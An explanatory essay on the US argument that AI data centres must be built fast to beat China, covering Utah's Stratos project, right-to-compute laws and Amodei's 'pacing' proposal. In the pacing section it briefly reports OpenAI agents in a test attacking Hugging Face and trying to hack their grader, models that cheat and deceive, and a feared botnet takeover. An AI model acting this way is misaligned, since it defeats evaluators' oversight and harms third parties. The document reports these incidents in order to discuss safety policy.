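# The Fear of Falling Behind as an Argument for AI Data Centres and Corporate Platforms

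## What the argument says and where it came from

The race argument is that a country must build AI infrastructure quickly, because otherwise a rival will build it first and benefit from it. Americans use the argument most, and for them the rival is nearly always China. The infrastructure is usually data centres, which are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models or store and process other data. Politicians and companies apply the argument to issues ranging from federal trade law to the future of a single valley.

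One such valley is in Box Elder County, in rural northern Utah. On 24 April 2026 the *Shark Tank* investor Kevin O'Leary spoke by video to the board of the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state agency that promotes development with some military connection. He proposed building a nine-gigawatt complex there, the Stratos Project, on 40,000 acres of private land. KPCW's *MIDA, ‘Shark Tank’ Kevin O’Leary announce new data center project area* (2026) reports that he told the board the project would show Americans that "this is what it takes to compete with the Chinese". Stuart Adams, the board's chair and president of the state Senate, said that "the country that controls AI will control the world". KSL's *Cox backs Box Elder County data center proposal* reports that about a week later Governor Spencer Cox told reporters that every state had an obligation to allow such buildings,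 and that Utah could not refuse and "let China win this technology race".

The project would use nine gigawatts of power, all from natural gas, in a state that uses about four on average, according to Axios' *3 things to know about Utah's massive proposed data center* (2026). MIDA had also cut the project's energy tax to 0.5%, from the 6% it could have charged. Its director, Paul Morris, told the board that the agency was rushing because "it's a competition." Since the tax cut was meant to lure O'Leary, Morris presumably meant competition with other places that might host the project, not with China. Rick Ellis, a resident, told the county's commissioners that people had heard "the sales pitch, the patriotic heartstrings" and now needed to make sure the project benefited them.

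The three commissioners approved it unanimously on 4 May, after protesters drove them into a separate room. Days later the governor's office announced that the developer would seek approval only for a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts. In June Republican primary voters ousted Adams, as KSL's *Data center fallout upends Utah politics, ousting Senate president* (2026) reported, along with two of the commissioners. In December the outgoing commission banned large data centres from the county's unincorporated land, but the ban does not apply to Stratos, which can still go ahead, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

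### Data centres, hyperscalers, grids and platforms

"The cloud" consists of thousands of nondescript buildings that use a great deal of electricity and water, as the University of Utah's *The elephant in the desert* points out. The buildings hold racks of computers, with specialised chips for AI work, and cooling equipment. Engineers usually measure a data centre's size by the power it draws. Utah's 48 existing data centres together draw 920 megawatts, according to KSL's *Beyond data centers* (2026), so Stratos at full size would need almost ten times as much.

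A hyperscaler is a company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that runs very large data centres and rents out their compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. The power grid is the network of power stations, lines and substations that carries electricity to every user in a region. Ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay regulated electricity bills, share much of the grid's cost, so a very large new customer matters even to people who live far from it. A data centre can also generate its own power. A 2025 Utah law requires this, and Stratos would burn gas from a pipeline that crosses its site.

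A platform is a company-run service on which others depend to reach AI models, computing power or customers. Suppose a small firm wants to add a language model to its accounting software. It opens an account on a platform, sends requests over the internet to a model in a data centre, and pays by use rather than buying its own chips. The data centre gets its electricity from a grid or its own power station. Google and Microsoft each run both the data centres and the platform, and sell models through it.

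The "American lead" in AI infrastructure belongs mostly to companies. US firms hold roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs.

### The five steps

Few people set the whole argument out. The economist Vance Ginn came close in June 2026, in the Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* (2026). Put in order, it runs like this:

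1. The rival will build whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds first, or builds most, gains a lasting advantage.
3. The rival's lead would be bad for freedom or security.
4. Our own lead depends on our companies building fast with few restrictions.
5. So the public should accept the costs.

Each of these can be true while its neighbours are false.

The claim that the rival will build *whatever we do* is harder to support than it looks, because it is about what would happen if we acted differently. Ginn writes that China "is not slowing down". Russ Walker, of a policy centre that backs the Utah project, cites 400 gigawatts of new Chinese power in two years as a reason for Utah to build (Walker (2026), *Utah can win this race*). Both are evidence that China is building, but they don't show whether it would build as much if the United States held back or the two governments agreed on limits. In local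 disputes the claim is often narrower. Cox said the Box Elder data centre is "going to be built somewhere else", according to the Daily Herald's *Cox talks data center and says he's not running for president*. Somewhere else could be Texas, in which case a refusal would lose Utah some tax revenue but would not set the United States back in a race with China. There are two disputes about this step. One is whether "they will do it anyway" is ever a good reason, which people also asked about earlier technology races. The other is whether China is running the same race at all.

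The claim about lasting advantage comes in two versions. In the "first" version, whoever crosses a threshold stays ahead for good. The threshold is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Cox came close to this version in May, when he spoke about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. He said "it's over" if China had got it first, and warned that if China wins the wider contest, "they lock us down". The "most" version is about market share. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Evidence against one version can leave the other unrefuted, since followers may copy a technical lead within months while customers stay with a supplier for years because moving is expensive. How much harm a slowdown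 would do depends heavily on which version is right and how fast leads fade.

The view that a Chinese lead would be bad for freedom or security is a political judgement, and many people who reject the rest of the argument share it. But the argument requires a Chinese lead to be worse than the actual alternative, a lead held by a handful of American companies, and speakers tend to leave this out. People who fear concentrated control whoever wins emphasise the comparison, as do governments elsewhere that would depend on American or Chinese platforms.

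The fourth step divides even people who agree about China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for tighter controls on chip exports to keep China behind. Nvidia, which makes the chips and profits from selling them, called such controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A lead might depend on chips or allies as much as on quick permits. If it does depend on speed, there is still the question of how much a given safety rule or environmental study slows things down. Those who would build first and those who would build on conditions, or more slowly, mostly disagree about this, and the companies that lobby against such rules have an obvious stake in the answer.

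The four claims before the conclusion about costs could all be true without showing that this valley should take this power station on these terms. Ginn accepts the strategic case but wants large users to pay their own way, so for Ginn the public's share of the bill should be small. This gap leads to the dispute over who pays for new power supply and for how long, and to the question of whether the public finds the argument persuasive. A county can also want a data centre for the revenue, with no thought of China. MIDA estimated that Box Elder would collect about $30 million a year after the first phase and up to $108 million at full size. O'Leary took the strategic reasoning further, suggesting on Fox News that opposition to the project might come from Chinese misinformation online, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Shark Tank’s Kevin O’Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data*.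 On that view, objecting to the costs helps China. O'Leary also accused a firm run by two Democratic consultants in Utah of being paid to work for the Chinese government, but offered no evidence, according to On Point's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*.

Someone who gives each of the first four claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A supporter can reasonably reply that a 41% chance of lasting domination by a hostile state would justify a great deal of construction and gas use. But the case for any single project or rule also depends on how much it changes the odds, and one data centre among hundreds probably changes them very little.

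### From China's 2017 plan to DeepSeek

China's State Council issued its plan for AI in July 2017. *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (China Justice Observer, 2017) summarises the plan's aims as keeping pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, making a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and leading the world by 2030. The council wanted to "build China's first-mover advantage", according to a translation of the plan, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (State Council, 2017). The idea that moving first brings an advantage was therefore official policy in Beijing too, and Americans who worried about it had not made it up. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes, though, that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

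American fears of losing an AI race to China date from that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by a critic of the race narrative. Mark Zuckerberg was soon making the argument against restrictions, telling the Senate in 2018 that if the United States limited innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors.

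Talk of an AI race in general is older. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. They then sorted each use by whether it explained the state of the world, motivated a change in it or criticised the frame itself. The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Most uses were explanatory. Among Americans who used the frame to motivate action, the most frequent came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.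 Abroad, they came from the French and Russian governments. The Pentagon's prominence is partly a result of the choice of outlets, since one of the three is devoted to defence. A search of English-language articles can also reveal little about how Chinese officials talk at home.

In a larger follow-up, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. The competition frame appeared 1,702 times, more than any of the three other frames they tracked, but in only about 1.4% of the AI coverage. Their keyword search also caught rivalry between companies, and Google was the organisation that appeared most often in these articles. More than 95% of the AI articles used none of the four frames. The competition frame was also no longer mainly a specialists' theme. Foreign-policy outlets had grown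 more varied in how they wrote about AI, while outlets for general readers seemed to have converged on competition.

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) turned the idea of a race into a programme for government. Congress had set up the commission in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," the commissioners wrote in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. These were mostly tasks for government, and lighter regulation of companies, now the usual conclusion, was not central to the commission's case. The same year CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, published an objection to the stronger phrase "arms race", on the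 grounds that competition between countries over military AI is real and dangerous but does not fit the traditional definition.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machinery for making them. Transformer recounts that WIRED traced the key work on the controls to a few officials, several of whom had earlier overlapped at CSET. The policy is hard to reconcile with the first step of the race argument, because anyone who expects export controls to work believes that how much China builds depends at least partly on what the United States does.

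ChatGPT came out a month later, and the idea spread among US officials that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive lead. Data centres became central to the argument. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China, and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

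On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own or rented machines. On the same day, his first back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". R1 is good evidence that China had capable developers close behind despite export controls. But it also casts doubt on whether a lead can last, because a follower with far less compute had just closed much of the gap.

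## The case for building first

Three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Vice President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that countries would win the future of AI "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). In March 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, sent the White House the company's proposals. The administration published its AI Action Plan in July, and *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) counts more than 90 policies in it. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (Crowdfund Insider, 2025) quotes David Sacks's reason for the plan, which was that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. The speech, the proposals and the plan already contain most of what people said for building first in 2026.

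### Two ways to win

The White House (2025) compared the contest to the space race in the plan's introduction. Both sides in that race could see that the finish line was the Moon, but AI has no agreed finish line. Some people who want to build first would put it at AGI, and others at a dominant share of the world market.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for reaching AGI first in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series that called for the trillion-dollar build-out. He extrapolated the growth in compute and in the efficiency of training methods, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He expected companies to then put AGI systems to work on AI research, where millions of copies might do a decade's work in a year. That would answer the objection, drawn from R1, that followers catch up within months, because a follower six months behind could then be years behind in effect.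 Aschenbrenner expected even a short lead to bring a decisive military advantage. He also wanted the lead for safety, because a comfortable one would give a country months to make its systems safe that it would not have in a close race.

Lehane (2025) explained why this takes so much compute. According to OpenAI, a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up takes a multiple of what the last one took. If the first step takes 10 units, the second takes 100 and the third 1,000. Reaching the next step therefore requires building on a far larger scale than anything so far. But the same formula means that a large lead in compute gives a much smaller lead in intelligence. American companies hold about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the base-10 logarithm of seven is about 0.85, which is less than one tenfold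 step. Lehane also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, so many can soon afford what only the leader can afford now. OpenAI answers that each step is worth far more than the one before, because the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". Much of the case for spending on this scale depends on that claim, but Lehane offered no evidence for it.

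The other aim is for the world to run on American chips, models and cloud services. Vance promised in Paris to keep American AI "the gold standard worldwide" and the "partner of choice" for other countries, according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). Under the Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the government would help companies sell the whole "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join an American alliance. The administration wrote that failing to meet those countries' demand would be "an unforced error" because they would turn to America's rivals.

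OpenAI called this "winning diffusion" and proposed sorting countries into three tiers, adapted from a Biden-era export rule. Countries that commit to using AI democratically would get the freest access. Those with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China would face stricter security terms. China and a few states aligned with it would get no access.

The two aims can call for opposite policies. Publishing the parameters of a company's best model helps the rival reach AGI first, but giving good models away is also one of the quickest ways to win market share, which is why the administration wrote that open models have "geostrategic value". *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) attacks the slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 partly on these grounds, since nobody can inspect or recall a model once anyone can download it. Leavy writes that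 China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months.

The same conflict arises over chips and building sites. A country racing to AGI would keep its best chips at home, and Aschenbrenner wanted the largest clusters built in the United States rather than in Gulf monarchies with cheap energy and money to invest. If the aim were to win customers, the country would sell to the Gulf and count the sale as a success. It wouldn't need data centres at home for that, because an American cloud company can run American technology in Malaysia as well as in Ohio.

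The administration put both aims into *America's AI Action Plan*. It wanted the most powerful AI systems in the world and stricter enforcement of chip controls, along with exports to allies. It also wrote that slow adoption, more than any shortage of models, was holding AI back. A defender can reply that the aims support each other, since foreign customers pay for the next training cluster and better models attract more customers. That is often true, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to approve a particular shipment of chips. In September 2026 Trump said that whoever wins AI, wins, a claim that Leavy quotes with approval and that fits either aim.

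### Why electricity and permits come first

People who would build first have different prizes in mind, but they mostly agree that the United States could lose its lead by failing to build enough infrastructure. Lehane thought the country was winning on talent and chips, but that China's authoritarian system had let it make massive progress on energy, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Jeannie Salo, who heads an advisory firm and an energy group, made the point most directly in July 2026 for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Salo wrote that America's engineers may keep up with China's and the country could still lose "because it fails to build the infrastructure AI requires".

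The case for building first rests on lead times. A company with enough money can order chips and put up a building in a year or two. Lehane says a transmission line to carry power there can take ten years or more, because federal, state, local and tribal authorities all have a say and the parties then have to agree on which customers pay. The slowest part determines when the data centre can open, and spending more on chips won't speed it up. McEwen, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, wrote in 2026 that neither chips nor models matter without data centres and electricity. He contrasted America, which he said decides its AI future "one zoning dispute at a time", with a Chinese plan, reportedly worth nearly $300 billion, to join data centres into a national computing grid.

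In the Action Plan, the administration complained that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build at the necessary speed. It proposed exempting data centres from full federal environmental review where they would not normally do significant harm, opening federal land to them and keeping existing power stations from closing early. OpenAI asked for more: a transmission programme as ambitious as the interstate highways of the 1950s, priority for data centres in the queue for gas turbines and transformers, and federal loans, tax credits and purchase guarantees. The company would profit from most of these measures, but it is also well placed to know whether it is running short of power.

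The administration's history is less sound than its engineering. It wrote that "American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s" while China was rapidly building out its grid. It was right about China, but American electricity generation roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s, then stayed flat for about fifteen years. The error weakens the argument only slightly, because fifteen years is still long enough for utilities and their suppliers to get out of the habit of building quickly.

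More awkwardly, the United States leads the world in data centre construction, as the administration itself wrote elsewhere in the plan, so the worry must be about the next few years. Salo does offer evidence relevant to that period. In the first three months of 2026, developers delayed or cancelled 75 major projects worth more than $130 billion amid organised local opposition. It is unclear from that total how many of the projects moved to another American county. The first loss Salo imagines is a cluster of chip factories going to Malaysia, which would hurt an American town without obviously helping China.

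Supporters of building first extend the argument from permits to rules on AI itself. VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI* quoted Vance's warning that a new industrial revolution "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators". Lehane argued that burdensome state AI laws slow only American companies, because states can enforce them less easily against Chinese ones. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states by early 2025. It wanted Congress to shield companies that voluntarily cooperated with federal agencies from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable in existence. On copyright, Lehane similarly argued that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on everything and American ones lose the protection of fair use.

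The mechanism is real, but its effect depends on the rule. A month of safety testing sets a developer back much less than losing most of its training data, and Lehane did not estimate how much delay any of the 781 bills would cause.

### Freedom as a reason to hurry

Vance told his Paris audience that AI would make people "more productive, more prosperous and more free", and that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans*. According to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he also said that hostile governments had already used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech". If much of what people read and write is going to pass through AI systems, the laws that bind their makers matter a great deal.

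Lehane developed this argument under the name "democratic AI", by which he meant a free market, freedom for developers and users who follow common-sense safety standards, and a bar on governments using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. He contrasted this with DeepSeek, which has to comply with the Chinese state's demands for user data and which the Communist Party could force to manipulate its models. The company would have to obey even if its staff were honourable. The point about data is weaker for an open-weight model, though, because a copy running on someone's own machines need not send anything to China.

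The rule against governments amassing power through AI applies to Washington too, and an American lead does not by itself enforce it. In the Action Plan, the administration said it would protect free speech by buying only from developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also wanted references to misinformation, diversity and climate change removed from the government's guidance on AI risk. Supporters see this as stopping officials from steering the output of models, but an official still has to judge which models are objective.

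Some people who hold this view also treat computing power as a liberty in its own right. Lehane wrote of a "freedom of intelligence", meaning the freedom to use and benefit from AGI, protected from both autocrats and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". He placed AGI at the end of a long line of inventions, from the domesticated horse to the smartphone, that let people do new things. By this reasoning, a county that refuses a data centre limits the freedom of everyone who might have used it.

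The administration made a more practical version of this argument. Anyone who needs large-scale compute must often sign a long contract with a hyperscaler, which few academics or start-ups can afford. The administration therefore wanted markets where people could buy compute the way traders buy commodities, for immediate or later delivery. It also valued open models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider. So these advocates see dependence on a few companies as a problem, and they expect more supply and competition to solve it.

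### Right-to-compute laws

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to write a right to compute into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a fundamental right to own and use technological tools from the state constitution's protections of property and free expression. Any government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights.

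The act defines "computational resources" broadly, to cover hardware, algorithms, platforms and infrastructure, and its test applies to county and city permits and ordinances as well as to state laws. A data centre's owner could therefore try to use the act against a county. Legislators named some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping "common law nuisances created by physical datacenter infrastructure". A nuisance is an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land, so constant loud noise would probably qualify, but a rise in the neighbours' electricity bills probably would not. The list of compelling interests is open-ended, however, so courts would have to decide whether higher bills count.

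Montana's legislators mentioned "adversarial nations" once in the Right to Compute Act, in the preamble. The operative sections rest on property and speech. The Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* quotes Governor Greg Gianforte likewise praising the right to "build, compute, and innovate on their own property". Someone who thinks the race with China is a myth could support the act without contradiction.

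Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which promotes such laws, argue that the laws protect a family's home server as much as a company's data centre, and that limits on private computing could force people to rely on centralised cloud providers. They cite California's SB 1047 as an example of a threat. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set duties for AI developers based on the scale of their computing. They concede that its thresholds would have covered only the largest developers, but they fear the precedent.

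Montana asks little of AI users in return. An organisation that lets an AI system control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk-management policy, but may do so after deploying the system. The enacted text does not require a shutdown mechanism or an annual review, although the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says the state requires both.

Legislators elsewhere have copied Montana with little success so far:

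- **New Hampshire:** the House killed a constitutional amendment. A separate bill, whose sponsor had an AI tool testify aloud, went to further study in 2026 and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).
- **Ohio:** a House committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) records, but the full House had not passed it by August.
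- **South Carolina and Virginia:** members introduced bills, and neither was moving in late April 2026.
- **Idaho:** a similar measure never got past committee, according to Gizmodo.

*State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) reports that most of these bills follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group. The report comes from the Local Solutions Support Center, whose staff oppose state laws that limit local governments' powers. ALEC's campaigning arm, ALEC Action, used the race argument in New Hampshire, warning in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that AI laws would cede America's edge to rivals such as the Chinese Communist Party and the United Arab Emirates.

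### What holders concede, and why they would not wait

The more careful advocates admit that data centres have local drawbacks. Salo calls the public's concerns legitimate and lists rising electricity bills, strained water supplies, noise, tax breaks that favour developers over residents, and companies that arrive with little explanation of what a community will get. McEwen grants that not every data centre belongs in every community. Oliver Roberts teaches law, co-heads a law firm's AI practice and runs an AI company. In *AI Data Centers Are America’s Key to the Future* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), Roberts admits that badly structured utility contracts can shift costs to households and small businesses.

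Unlike opponents, they treat each drawback as something that better pricing or design can fix. Roberts points to states that are creating separate electricity rates for data centres. McEwen wants data centres to generate and store power on site and perhaps sell the surplus. He also cites Virginia's legislative watchdog, which found data centres' current water use sustainable but called for better planning as demand grows. Vance Ginn writes in the Washington Examiner that closed-loop cooling sharply cuts the need for fresh water. He argues that prices should rise where water or power is scarce, until companies bear the cost.

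McEwen and Salo also suspect that some of the opposition comes from abroad. McEwen cites OpenAI's disclosure that China was probably behind an online campaign blaming AI infrastructure for household power prices. If OpenAI is right, the Chinese government would like fewer American data centres. That doesn't settle whether data centres are raising power prices, which residents can check on their bills.

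These writers oppose waiting mainly because they think the harms of building are easier to undo than the harms of delay. A regulator can correct an unfair electricity rate next year, but nobody can recover years lost to delay. Salo imagines a foreign adversary in 2030 whose AI-run command network redirects an entire supply chain in hours, while the American military waits for computing capacity held up by permit disputes. Ginn argues that refusing data centres would not reduce demand for them, because Americans would keep using AI and cloud services, and that the jobs, tax revenue and strategic gains would go wherever the data centres were built.

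This is a good reason to hurry if a lost lead is hard to recover and the local damage is easy to repair, but neither is certain. R1 showed that a follower can catch up quickly, and a gas-fired power station built for a data centre may run for decades. The argument also supports building quickly more than it supports giving developers cheap terms. Making a developer pay for its own power lines need not delay construction if the rule is clear from the start. Roberts is impatient with local opposition but comes close to this view, writing that the real question is "where and under what conditions" to build.

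## The case for building on conditions or at a slower pace

Some people agree that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous but don't think the United States must therefore move as fast as it can. The most prominent is Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in September 2026 asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. Others apply similar reasoning to building sites, and would let a developer build a data centre if it pays for the power lines, protects the water supply and opens its records to regulators. The slowdown Amodei proposes concerns how companies train and use models, so a person could support it and still want data centres built quickly.

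### From coalition to slowdown

Amodei used to argue for speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he proposed an "entente" strategy in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals. The coalition would gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. The physicist Max Tegmark thought the strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", regardless of one's views on ethics or geopolitics. Amodei's position was then close to that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also wanted to scale quickly and protect the lead.

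Amodei defended the chip controls in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, saying that if the two countries are close, it makes sense for both to keep pushing ahead. By that logic, a wide gap makes the contest less reckless because the leader can be more careful. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and saw no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" in the critical years. Anthropic wrote in May that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to stop China from evading export controls and stop distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

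In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello, and AI to the hobbits trying to hurry him. By September he wanted AI development to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in July, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

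He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, he thought, if companies spent the time on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals people intend. His name for this was "pacing", and he proposed three steps:

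1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
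3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei gave up less on China than his critics suggest. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and held that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. He therefore wanted the largest possible lead, to provide "breathing room", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and acting against model theft and unauthorised distillation. These are largely the measures of 2024, but Amodei now wanted to use much of the lead for safety.

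The American lead over China may be too short to allow for a slowdown. Amodei wanted a year or two for alignment, which is as long as the whole lead that Anthropic had hoped in May to secure by 2028. American companies could take that time and stay ahead only if export controls held China back further or China slowed down as well.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. A country with the best model may still lack the factories to build drones that use it. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as barely controllable when he discusses safety and as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. That is a little unfair, since Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would face the same alignment risks, and that China could dominate democracies militarily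 if its projects avoided those risks. It is harder to answer Bauschard's other worry, that Beijing might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it believed that an American lead was about to become permanent. In that case, a bigger lead would allow more time for safety work but also make a war more likely.

### What Amodei wants in law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from asking companies to cooperate to asking Congress to compel them. The proposed law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

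The speed limit is the most original of these proposals. Normally a company can use a new model to help design the next one as soon as the new model is good enough, so each model can speed up the development of its successor. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The government could also block a model's release, or its training inside a company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to act on parts of this proposal. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day version of the wait.

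He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, summarises his answer to the worry about China: the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed three bills on chip controls and praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

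Amodei also opposed letting a federal law override stricter state rules on frontier safety in most areas, and wanted companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. OpenAI had asked in 2025 for protection from state rules, arguing that they slowed only American firms. Amodei's position implies that such rules are meant to slow companies somewhat.

### Where the rivals agreed

*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that three of Amodei's competitors endorsed the first essay within hours of its publication on 12 September, though they agreed on different things. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk also reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors inspect one another's models before release. Demis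 Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. He preferred his own plan for an industry-wide standards body, which would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman went furthest, agreeing that companies had to pace frontier development and promising to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

OpenAI responded with its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. The plan's first principle is that companies should limit how far AI exceeds human ability and raise the limit as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the test should be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

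OpenAI would locate the thresholds partly by using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the probabilities it gives the correct tokens have a geometric average of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure on 22 November. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he concedes it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The article also notes that OpenAI gave governments no specific role and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

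In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety. It said this came at "a real competitive cost", and it did not know whether other labs were being as careful. The race argument applies to companies as well as countries. Each company can say that a rival will build the model anyway, and a shared rule removes that excuse only for the companies it covers.

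### "A winner and a loser"

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days. On 29 September he said that the contest would have "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If he is right, any slowdown risks losing everything. Yet on the same day he signed an accord with six technology executives, including Amodei, committing their companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Trump therefore accepts safeguards, at least voluntary ones, but objects to slowing down.

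In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that Altman replied to Trump that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Amodei replies that he would not let China pass, since he would slow down only as much as the lead over China allows. That works if officials can measure the lead and notice in time when it shrinks.

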